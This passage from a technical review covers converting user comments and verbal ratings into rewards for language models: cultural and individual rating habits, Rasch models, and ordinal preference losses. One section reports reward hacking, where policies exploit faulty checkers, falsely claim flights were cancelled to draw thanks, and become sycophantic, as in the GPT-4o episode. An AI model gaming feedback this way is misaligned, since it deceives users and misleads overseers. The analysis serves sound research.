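*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference between praise and complaints. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of the conversations in its data and satisfaction in 5%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to avoid the replies users complained about improved from 48.7 to 51.1 on WildBench, while one trained to prefer the praised replies fell to 37.9. The praised replies came from older chatbots and may have been worse than what the model could already write, so the comparison doesn't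 show that praise itself is useless.

Together, the studies support using complaints more readily than thanks. A complaint often contains a fact about what the user wanted, and people have little social reason to invent one. Thanks take little effort and are expected, as the model of polite speech would predict. A developer could therefore set a low confidence threshold for accepting complaints and a much higher one for praise, at least where wrongly accepting praise does more harm than missing a real compliment.

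### Training a policy to draw thanks

The policy in Kongsilp's experiments only imitated accepted attempts. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever earns more reward, so it can turn an occasional false accept into a habit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the researchers made the checker for simple reasoning tasks accept wrong answers containing the keyword "python". The policy's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% without the fault. When the fault rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A fault that worked only half the time did little harm, because it gave the policy too small an advantage.

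*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), however, found that the share of false accepts didn't grow during training with ordinary, incomplete code tests, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. Those tests still accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, which wasn't true of the thanks from airline customers.

A customer-service policy could easily earn undeserved thanks by saying "All your flights are cancelled" whether or not it had cancelled them, because a customer who can't see the database would usually believe it. A cheerful tone and a confident claim are also much easier to learn than the correct sequence of database changes. Even without a search for ways to earn thanks, the success rate of one of Kongsilp's larger models in daily practice fell from 17% to under 1% within 25 days, while its conversations grew from about 15 agent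 turns to 22.

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The ratings were also button presses that recorded real approval, so the problem didn't come from a converter misreading users' words.

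OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Brown and colleagues mention a release with the same fault, without naming the lab, as an example of a problem that extensive offline evaluations missed. A trial that measures how much users like the answers can't detect this fault, because the policy has learned to produce answers that users like.

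Kongsilp recommends trusting a verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding outcomes that the developer can verify. Later actions, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, may also help because politeness doesn't distort them, though they may take weeks to arrive. In the meantime, a developer can look up the true outcome for a random sample of accepted reactions. If 80% of them followed failures, as in the customer-service test, a sample of ten would contain at least five failures more than 99% of the time.

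## Adjusting for culture, language and individual habit

The right score for a comment can depend on who wrote it, even when the comment is a clear verdict. YouGov ran its survey of evaluative words in both the United States and Britain, and the results only partly fit the stereotype of British reserve. Of the 31 words that averaged below 8 out of 10 in both countries, Britons rated 28 of them lower than Americans did. But Britons gave higher ratings to eight of the nine strongest words of praise.

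| Word | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| perfect | 9.16 | 8.75 |
| outstanding | 9.11 | 8.59 |
| excellent | 8.95 | 8.67 |
| average | 5.09 | 5.43 |
| mediocre | 4.29 | 4.28 |
| terrible | 1.75 | 2.23 |
| appalling | 1.34 | 2.64 |
| abysmal | 1.21 | 2.55 |

Britons spread the words over more of the scale, with 7.41 points between "terrible" and "perfect", compared with 6.52 for Americans. Adding a constant to every British score would bring the two countries' scores closer at the bottom and push them further apart at the top. Stretching the American scores would help at both ends, but it can't change the order of the words, and Britons rank "abysmal" and "appalling" below "terrible" while Americans rank them above it. Americans may just be less familiar with those two words. A converter needs separate British and American numbers for words like these.

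Britons in the survey rated most of the milder words less favourably than Americans did. This gives little support to people who assume that Britons understate their praise and that a reader should adjust it upwards. However, the survey only shows how people score a word in isolation, not how good an answer has to be before they call it "good".

Indirect phrases are a bigger problem because the two countries can disagree about polarity. YouGov also asked Britons and Americans to choose between a literal and a dismissive translation of some polite phrases:

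| Phrase | Dismissive translation | Britons choosing it | Americans choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With the greatest respect" | "I think you are an idiot" | 68% | 40% |
| "I'll bear it in mind" | "I've forgotten it already" | 55% | 38% |
| "I hear what you say" | "I disagree and do not want to discuss it further" | 48% | 32% |

YouGov took the phrases from a humorous meme, so the answer choices were cruder than real interpretations would be. Even so, 45% of Britons thought "I hear what you say" meant "I accept your point of view". Knowing that the writer is British is hardly enough to determine what that phrase means, so a converter should probably abstain from scoring it.

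### What explains the differences over "quite" and "very"

Britons might interpret a phrase differently because the words mean something else in British English, or because they expect speakers to be more polite. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* describes three experiments designed to separate these explanations.

In the first, 23 people from the UK and 26 from the US read short scenes containing remarks such as "You've been very helpful", then rated how helpful the speaker had found the other person. The remarks used seven adjectives, each appearing alone and with "slightly", "kind of", "quite", "very" or "extremely". The researchers expressed each rating as the number of standard deviations from that participant's average, then measured how much each modifier changed the rating.

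Both groups put the five modifiers in the same order of strength. "Quite" strengthened an adjective by 0.28 standard deviations less for the British participants than for the Americans, and "very" strengthened it by 0.28 more. The other three showed no reliable difference. The British participants read "quite" as weaker only with unfavourable adjectives such as "boring", which is surprising because the usual warning to Americans is about "quite good". With so few participants, this result could easily change in a larger study.

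The second experiment, with 39 people, moved the same words from the speaker to a narrator, who has nobody to be polite to. The British-American difference in interpreting "very" disappeared, but the difference for "quite" remained, which suggests that "quite" has a different literal meaning in the two countries. In the third experiment, 40 people rated how polite each remark was. These ratings helped predict how people interpreted the modifiers, but differences between British and American ratings did not help explain the differences in interpretation.

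The researchers then fitted a version of Yoon and colleagues' polite-speech model to data from the first experiment. In this model, speakers balance being informative, being kind and being brief. The researchers defined each modifier's literal meaning by a lower and an upper threshold, and used the politeness ratings to measure kindness. They compared versions that let different parts of the model vary between the countries. AIC and BIC both measure how closely a model fits the data and add a penalty for extra parameters, which is heavier in BIC. Lower values are better.

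| What could differ between the countries | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 15 | 22,530 | 22,622 |
| weight on kindness | 16 | 22,532 | 22,629 |
| cost and weight on informativeness | 17 | 22,507 | 22,611 |
| meaning of "quite" | 17 | 22,485 | 22,590 |
| meaning of "very" | 17 | 22,489 | 22,593 |
| meanings of all modifiers | 27 | 22,491 | 22,656 |
| everything | 30 | 22,448 | 22,631 |

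The researchers prefer the last version, which has the best AIC, and conclude that literal meaning, cost and informativeness all contribute. By BIC, however, that version is worse than one that assumes no differences, and the best version changes only the meaning of "quite". Kindness explained almost nothing on either measure, and removing it from the model barely affected the fit. The politeness ratings may have been a poor measure of kindness, and a single weight for each country hides variation between regions and social classes. Still, the results support separate British and American values for "quite" more than a general allowance for British politeness.

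### Response styles

Converting each person's ratings to distances from their own average also removes differences caused by some people giving higher or more extreme ratings whatever the question. Survey researchers call such habits response styles. The main ones are tendencies to agree, to disagree, and to favor either the ends or the middle of a scale.

*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a study of 26 countries. Japanese respondents used the middle of the scale most, agreed least and disagreed most. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the middle, while those in Malaysia and India tended to do the reverse. But ethnic Chinese respondents in Malaysia generally fell between Malay respondents and those in China and Hong Kong, so a single correction for "Malaysians" would fit neither the Malay nor the ethnic Chinese respondents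 well. People also gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English than to ones in their native language.

A later study by Harzing and colleagues found that using a seven-point scale instead of a five-point one reduced middle and extreme responses but had little effect on the tendencies to agree or disagree. Asking people to rank the options removed all four tendencies. Developers get a similar benefit when one person compares two answers.

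These results come from surveys in which people ticked boxes. Someone who avoids the ends of a scale may also avoid words like "perfect" and "useless", but a developer would have to check this before applying a correction from a survey to written comments.

Predicting a country's response style from a general theory of its culture would be risky, because findings conflict. *Individual and culture level components of survey response styles* reports that extreme responding is most common in cultures that favour self-reliance. *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites a study that found more of it in collectivist settings, where people put more weight on their ties to others.

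Adjusting for response style can change a study's conclusions. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed a survey of 45 countries. In the original analysis, reported experiences of love grew more intense with economic development up to a point and then declined. After allowing for differences in extreme responding, Ulitzsch and colleagues could no longer tell whether there was a curve (the coefficient was −0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.01). They recommend trying more than one method of adjustment because none is clearly the best.

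### Polite criticism in other languages

A language model that converts comments into rewards must recognise criticism before anyone can adjust its strength, and this seems harder outside English. Brown and colleagues searched for mistakes that models make when classifying politeness, starting from a dataset in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. OpenAI's o3-mini had trouble with criticism that was firm but polite, and Llama 3.3 70B with remarks that mixed facts and condescension. In one Japanese test sentence, the writer apologises, then says that a text is very confusing and its main points are unclear. A converter should score that as strong criticism despite the apology. Language models generated the test questions, so some apparent errors may be disagreements between models.

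*Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) tested whether models recognise indirect requests in conversations with images. Models rarely failed for lack of cultural knowledge in English but frequently did in Korean, where they often understood the words and the scene without realising that the speaker wanted something done. Even HyperCLOVA, a model specialised in Korean, only occasionally identified the request. Indirect requests are often also complaints, as when a user says that an answer is rather long and hopes for a shorter one.

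Models can also follow the wrong rules of politeness. *We Politely Insist* (2025) tests them on taarof, a Persian system of courtesy in which people are expected to refuse an offer at first and play down compliments. Some models immediately accepted a colleague's offer of lunch and thanked them warmly. The experiment tested what models say, so it doesn't show how well they interpret feedback. But a converter that takes ritual courtesy literally could give a routine compliment a high score.

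None of these experiments asked models to score criticism of an AI's answer. A developer who collects feedback in Korean or Persian would need to compare the converter's scores for some common phrases, including indirect ones, with scores from native speakers.

### Standardising each person's scores

Developers can also correct for individual habits without knowing anything about a person's background. The simplest method is to standardise each person's scores using that person's own mean and standard deviation, as GRPO standardises rewards within a group of answers.

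Suppose a converter scores Ana's three comments at 9, 9 and 8, and Ben's three comments at 6, 6 and 5. Ana's mean is 8.67 and Ben's is 5.67, and both have a standard deviation of 0.47. Their standardised scores are identical, at 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41.

This is correct if Ana and Ben judged equally good answers and Ana is more generous. If Ana received better answers, standardising erases a real difference of three points. The appendix to *ELQA* (2022), which used this method to compare answers to questions about English, explains that a standardised score only shows how an output compares with the others that the same person saw.

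Dividing by the standard deviation causes a second problem. If Carla's scores are 9, 5 and 1, they become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Her 1 now ranks above Ana's 8, because Ana's scores varied so little. Subtracting the mean without dividing avoids this, but it keeps any differences in how widely people spread their scores. Either way, everyone's average becomes zero, so a developer can't use the results to see whether the policy is improving.

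Standardising scores by worker can change which system ranks first. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw and standardised scores produced different rankings of translation systems, though the difference doesn't show which ranking was right.

No correction is necessary if every rater scores every item. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four people scored proposals from 148 team submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Because each of them scored every submission, the differences in severity cancelled out when the researchers compared teams. Those differences did lower a common measure of agreement to nearly zero, even though the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55. Low agreement can therefore reflect how severely people tend to score more than what they think of the work.

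Adjusting for individual habit is much harder with chatbot users, because each one usually judges only the answers in their own conversations. Their habits may also affect the quality of those answers. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, gave five models requests that varied in politeness and found that polite requests raised average answer quality by up to 11%. The effect depended on the language and the model, with assertive requests doing best in Spanish and deferential ones in Hindi. A rude user may therefore give low scores partly because the chatbot gave them worse answers, and standardising the scores would hide this.

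### Shared reference items

A developer can find out whether Ana is generous by having her and Ben comment on the same answers. The correction has four steps:

1. Choose reference answers that range from poor to excellent.
2. Have every reviewer comment on them, without saying which answers they are.
3. Subtract the average score for each reference answer from the reviewer's score. The average of these differences is the reviewer's offset.
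4. Subtract the offset from the reviewer's other scores.

Suppose three reference answers average 8, 5 and 2 across all the reviewers. If Ana scores them 10, 7 and 4, her offset is +2, and her other scores of 9, 9 and 8 become 7, 7 and 6. If Ben scores them 7, 4 and 1, his offset is −1, and his other scores of 6, 6 and 5 also become 7, 7 and 6. The adjusted scores again treat the two sets of answers as equally good, but this time there is evidence for it, because Ana scored the same reference answers three points higher than Ben did. If they had given the reference answers the same scores, the three-point difference in their other scores would have remained.

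Survey researchers adjust for differences in how people use rating scales by having every respondent rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people or situations. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025) used descriptions of lives to control for how people used a 0–10 life satisfaction scale. *The effect of response style on self-reported Conscientiousness across 20 countries* used respondents' ratings of 30 imaginary people to estimate each sample's preference for extreme and neutral answers. Correcting for that preference changed how the samples ranked on Conscientiousness.

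The method assumes that people judge the reference items by the same standards as everything else, and that everyone sees the same qualities in them. Both assumptions can fail. A programmer may be strict about code but generous about poems, so reference poems would give the wrong offset for comments on code. Reference items also take up reviewers' time. That is reasonable to ask of paid reviewers, but few ordinary users would comment on a set of test answers before asking their own question.

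### Separating quality from severity

A Rasch model can estimate everyone's severity from whatever overlap exists, even if no answer has a comment from every reviewer. It is a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners mark different sets of essays. The version with several raters is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries in this form:

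$$\log\frac{P(\text{category }c+1)}{P(\text{category }c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here θ is the quality of output i, and ρ is the severity of rater r. The difficulty δ is higher for criteria on which high scores are hard to get. The threshold τ is higher when it takes more quality to move from category c to the next.

For example, suppose the categories are "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5. If an answer has a quality of 1 and the criterion has a difficulty of 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

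| Reviewer's severity | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 0% | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% |
| +1 (severe) | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |

The lenient reviewer will probably call the answer "excellent", while the severe one is as likely to call it "fair" as "good". Fitting the model works backwards from the recorded ratings to find the qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that make those ratings most probable. The developer then uses the estimated quality, θ, as the corrected score.

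Reviewers' severity can be estimated only if they rate some of the same answers. If Ana alone rates a set of answers and rates nothing else, adding 1 to her severity and 1 to the quality of each of those answers leaves every θ − ρ unchanged, so the data can't show whether she is severe. Indirect links are enough, as when Ana shares some answers with Ben and Ben shares others with Carla, but estimates are less reliable when there are few links.

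In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people had given to news summaries for OpenAI. They let the thresholds differ between raters, which separates severity from a preference for the middle of the scale. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were relatively severe. One of the severe raters also strongly favoured the middle.

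An older model called T5 was the best summariser by average rating, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked highest, above even the summaries written by people. Severe raters had judged one of those two models. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the statistical model separately for each system because a joint version didn't work, which makes comparisons between systems less secure. They describe the results as a proof of concept.

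Researchers have also used Rasch models to study language models as raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of social media comments, then placed the models on a scale calibrated with ratings from more than 11,000 people. All nine reported hateful features more readily than the median person. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for reporting hateful features (a correlation of 0.52).

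Some of the models' thresholds were out of order. On questions about violence and genocide, for instance, the threshold for a higher category was sometimes at a lower level of hatefulness than the threshold for the category below it. The models still agreed closely on the violence question, so an ordinary agreement check wouldn't have revealed the problem. A developer could merge the affected categories.

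The models' severity also changed with the order of the questions and the group a comment attacked. Reversing the order made four of the nine models significantly stricter about what counted as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful category were 1.84 times as high in the original order. The group attacked had a significant effect in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. Subtracting one offset for each model would not correct for these changes.

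A language model's severity on one task also doesn't predict its severity on another. In *Judging the Judges*, a Rasch analysis of essay marking, the language model was about as severe as the human expert. People's severity varies too. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes the usual statistical models for assuming that a rater is equally severe on every subject and throughout the work, and proposes a version that relaxes these assumptions. Relaxing each one adds parameters, which require more ratings per person.

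### Partial correction for people with few comments

Most users leave very few comments, and an offset estimated from three of them is mostly noise. The standard solution is to apply only part of the estimated offset. If a person has written n comments, the best fraction is

$$\frac{v}{v+\sigma^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+k},\qquad k=\frac{\sigma^2}{v}$$

where v is the variance of people's true offsets, and σ² is the variance of a single comment around what that person's offset would predict. If true offsets have a standard deviation of 1 point and single comments have one of 3 points, then k is 9. This is the same arithmetic that gives a hedged comment less influence than a firm one.

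| Comments (n) | Share of the offset applied when k = 9 | Correction if the estimated offset is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 25% | +0.5 |
| 9 | 50% | +1.0 |
| 27 | 75% | +1.5 |
| 81 | 90% | +1.8 |

A person with three comments who seems to score 2 points too low gets a correction of half a point, and someone with no comments gets no correction.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this idea to reward models. Raj trained one reward model on everyone's preferences, then fitted a line for each person that converts its rewards into that person's own scores. The line has an offset and a slope, since some people also stretch or compress the scale, and Raj pulled both towards the population average by a formula of this kind. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in predicting new scores from 0 to 100 for 1,394 people, each with at least six ratings:

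| Correction | Error |
|---|---|
| none | 27.13 |
| one line for everyone | 25.52 |
| a separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| separate lines, partly corrected | 23.33 |

Most of the improvement over a single line came from treating people separately. Partial correction added a little more, and would probably matter more for people with fewer than six ratings. In a reinforcement-learning test with a different reward model, training on uncorrected rewards collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, while training on corrected rewards did not. But when Raj trained reward models to score coherence, the correction made predictions worse for two of three Llama models.

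Raj's method compares each person's scores with the reward model's predictions, so people don't have to rate the same answers. But if a user keeps complaining about a fault that the reward model can't detect, the method treats the complaints as a harsh scoring habit. Even if the offsets help predict people's scores more accurately, that doesn't prove they are only habits. Part of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the rewards, because knowing who usually gives high scores helps with prediction, whatever the reason for those scores.

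Raj also proves that a correction of this kind never changes the order of one person's scores if the slope is positive. It therefore can't improve a reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person prefers. It matters when a developer uses the size of the rewards or compares scores from different people.

### Correcting by nationality or group

With three comments and a k of 9, three quarters of a person's estimated offset comes from the population average. A developer could instead use the average for the person's nationality, language or other group. Suppose reviewers from one country score 1 point low on average, and a new reviewer from that country seems to score 2 points low after three comments. The estimated offset is then 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × (−1) = −1.25, compared with −0.5 if the developer uses a population average of zero.

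This can help when there is little data on the individual and the group really does have a different habit. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* warns that researchers who ignore response styles can mistake them for real differences between groups. The British and American word scores can also help a developer who knows that a user is American start with a better value for "abysmal".

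But the correction is wrong for anyone who doesn't fit the group. If the new reviewer is no harsher than average, and their three comments show an offset of zero, the group-based estimate is still −0.75, so the correction wrongly raises their later scores by 0.75 points. The error shrinks to 0.25 points after 27 comments, but most users never write that many.

How often this happens depends on how much people differ within groups, and several studies suggest they differ a great deal. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how 2,614 individuals had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and sentiment. Telling the model a person's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose other ratings it had seen in training. Giving it an identification number for each person worked much better,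 and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. The attributes had helped mainly for people whose combination of them was unique and so served as a kind of identification number.

The attributes gave a negligible improvement for people the model had never seen, who are the ones who need group corrections. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) also found no significant benefit from such attributes in predicting ratings of toxic content. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members.

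Neither set of results rules out a correction for nationality or language, since Orlikowski and colleagues did not include those attributes. Raj came closer by testing whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained people's offsets and slopes. Only the link between gender and offset survived a correction for multiple tests, and gender explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets. If offsets had a standard deviation of 10 points, adjusting for gender would reduce it to 9.9. Similarly, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, found that differences in how people space the points on a scale were largely individual and unrelated to observable characteristics.

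These findings are compatible with Harzing's, because an average difference between two countries can be real but small compared with the differences between people in each country. Group corrections seem most justified for particular words and phrases, where the developer is in effect translating between dialects. They seem much less justified as a way to adjust for how generous or severe a nationality is in general.

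Correcting for a group's rating habits can also remove real dissatisfaction. Suppose a chatbot's answers deserve an average of 7 in English and 5 in Korean, and both groups of users score them accurately. If a developer subtracts each group's average, the two groups will appear equally satisfied. This may do limited harm to training, because subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which policy is best, and Korean users mostly comment on answers to Korean prompts. But the developer loses the evidence that the Korean answers need work. A developer who selects the conversations with the highest corrected scores for further training would also select too many bad Korean ones.

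Shared reference answers can also help. If bilingual reviewers confirm that a set of Korean and English answers is equally good, and Korean users still score the Korean answers lower than English speakers score the English ones, the remaining gap probably reflects how Korean users use words or what they expect from an answer. A developer can correct for a habit of writing "fine" instead of "great", but if Korean users find an answer too informal, the low score is accurate for them and the policy should learn from it.

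## Training a reward model on ordered verbal labels

Developers can avoid much of the work of interpreting comments by giving raters a fixed list of phrases. A rater usually sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better and by how much. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, raters graded the preferred answer on an ordinal scale of "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better". Comparing answers also removes one source of error, because a severe rater is usually severe about both. The developer still has to decide how the reward model should use the difference between "slightly" and "significantly".

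### Keeping only the winner

Many developers ignore that difference. Lambert reports that developers most commonly keep only which answer won, and that no way of using the strength of a preference has become standard. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as the same and discarded every comparison with a weaker label.

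The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the preferred answer's reward minus the other answer's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This loss shrinks as Δ grows, whichever phrase the rater chose, so unanimous slight preferences produce a very large reward gap.

The plain loss also weights every label equally, although weak preferences are less reliable. Meta's helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 agreed with raters on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of "negligibly better" ones, where random guessing would agree on 50%. Raters also agreed with one another more often on the clearer pairs.

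Keeping only the stronger labels can waste more than half the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare most pairs of answers, using "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. They averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. The result was zero for 22% of pairs, because the raters disagreed about the winner, and "slightly better" for another 33%.

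### Margins, loss weights and soft labels

Developers have tried three ways of building the strength of a preference into the loss by hand. *Llama 2* introduced a margin m, which it subtracts from the gap:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$$

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, compare all three methods and give one of Meta's settings for m as 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest phrase to the weakest. Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by a weight w of 3, 2 or 1:

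$$-w\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

Apple introduced the soft label for its 2024 language models. It sets a target probability p that the preferred answer wins:

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Apple used targets of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for its four phrases.

Suppose the reward model currently scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other. For two labels, the table shows the loss under each method and the push, which is how fast the loss falls as this gap widens.

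| Method | Loss, "significantly better" | Loss, "slightly better" | Push, "significantly better" | Push, "slightly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| margin | 2.127 | 0.693 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| weight | 0.940 | 0.313 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| soft label | 0.363 | 0.563 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

With a margin of 3, a gap of 3 has the same loss as a gap of zero under the plain method. A gap of 1 has an even higher loss because it is well below the margin, although the model has the order right. Wang and colleagues object that such a high loss could pull the model away from correct predictions. That concern is fair if only the order matters, but if the rater's "significantly" is accurate, a gap of 1 is too small. The margin also sets no upper limit on the gap, which is a weakness for "slightly better". Training keeps widening the gap past 1, as if the rater had said "at least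 slightly better".

The weight has the same effect as including a "significantly better" pair three times in the data, so it matters most when comparisons conflict. It doesn't set a larger target for the gap between the two answers' rewards. Suppose one rater finds answer A significantly better and two find answer B slightly better. The plain loss puts B ahead by 0.69, while the weighted loss puts A ahead by 0.41. If all three had called B slightly better, the gap would grow without limit under either loss. The method in effect treats a strong preference as more reliable evidence about which answer is better, and this fits Meta's figures.

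Only the soft label sets a target for the gap. The loss is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, which happens at gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62 for Apple's four phrases. A gap of 1 is close to the target for "slightly better", so training barely changes it. The loss at that gap is 0.563, and the lowest possible loss for that label is 0.562. For "negligibly better", training would narrow the gap toward 0.62. The soft label solves the problem of raters who all have the same slight preference, but the developer still has to justify choosing 0.75 for "slightly better" over 0.7 or 0.8.

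The evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the three. Apple found that soft labels worked better than a margin. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of answers with known winners. The plain loss and the margin both scored 91.5, and the weight scored 92.7. They also trained chat models directly on the same comparisons, using versions of Direct Preference Optimization with the three losses. On a set of hard user requests, these models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way.

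*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that a margin alone helped little on pairs with strong preferences, because the model already scored those answers far apart. Combining a margin with soft labels worked well on these pairs. *Llama 2* reports that the margin improved accuracy on clearly different answers but tended to split the scores into two groups. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

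### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of these methods describes how a rater chooses a phrase, so developers must pick the numbers by intuition. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In their main version, the rater perceives the reward gap with random error and chooses the phrase whose interval contains the perceived gap. Training estimates the rewards and the thresholds between the intervals together.

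Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for when the other answer is better. A perceived gap between 0.5 and 1.5 produces "slightly better", so

$$P(\text{slightly better})=\sigma(1.5-\Delta)-\sigma(0.5-\Delta)$$

With a true gap of 1, this is 0.622 − 0.378 = 0.245. The other labels follow in the same way:

| Label for the answer that is ahead by 1 | Interval | Probability |
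|---|---|---|
| significantly worse | below −3 | 0.018 |
| worse | −3 to −1.5 | 0.058 |
| slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| about equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
| better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.258 |
| significantly better | above 3 | 0.119 |

The gap is in the middle of the interval for "slightly better", but "better" is a little more probable because its interval is wider. Afsharrad and colleagues treat the label whose interval contains the gap and the most probable label as equivalent predictions. These labels can differ, as they do here, so a developer should specify which one an accuracy figure uses.

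The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the rater chose. For "significantly better" this is 2.127, the same as the margin loss in the previous example, because the top interval has no upper end and its lower threshold equals the margin of 3. The methods differ on the middle labels. For "slightly better", ordinal regression penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small, and the loss in this example is lowest at a gap of 1.

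Afsharrad and colleagues also tested a version with separate negative thresholds, suggesting that people may be more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism. The symmetric version usually did better. "A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" describe the same choice, so separate thresholds mainly help if the order of the answers affects raters. Order may have affected raters in Wang and colleagues' data, where they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though better models may have written more of the second answers.

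Their third version, the all-threshold loss, adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. As printed, its formula assigns "about equal" and "slightly better" to the same interval, so anyone using it should check the indices first.

### Why the thresholds need regularisation

Nothing described so far fixes the scale of the rewards. Suppose a rater chose "slightly better" for the pair in the example. If training doubles every reward and threshold, the gap becomes 2, the interval becomes 1 to 3, and the label's probability rises from 0.245 to 0.462. Multiplying the original values by 10 instead raises it to 0.987. The model then appears nearly certain of the label, although it has learned nothing more about the answers.

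Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair has a gap inside the correct interval, enlarging the scale always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. Pairs in the wrong interval discourage a larger scale, because their loss grows roughly in proportion to it. But a large reward model can fit most of its training labels, so few of these pairs remain. In their experiment, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

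The remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. This regularisation penalises large thresholds, which stabilises them. The rewards also stabilise because they have to fit between the thresholds. Values of λ from 0.1 to 5 worked best. At 0.1 the thresholds jumped suddenly, and Afsharrad and colleagues excluded models saved during these jumps because the models' rewards were unreliable.

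Since λ affects the size of the rewards, a developer who changes it may also need to adjust β, the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. Learned thresholds don't settle how to make trade-offs either, because they depend partly on how consistently raters distinguish the phrases.

### Accuracy on benchmarks and on the labels

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two sets of human comparisons. These are the average RewardBench scores, with symmetric thresholds for ordinal regression:

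| Training data | Model | Margin | Weight | Soft label | Ordinal regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | **0.843** |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 0.749 | **0.800** | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | **0.807** | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | **0.807** |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 0.727 | **0.756** | 0.699 | 0.749 |
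| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | **0.764** |

Ordinal regression scores highest in three of the six rows, and a simpler method scores highest in the other three. Averaged over all six, ordinal regression scores 0.785 and the weight scores 0.768. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, the symmetric version scores highest in four of the six cases. All runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

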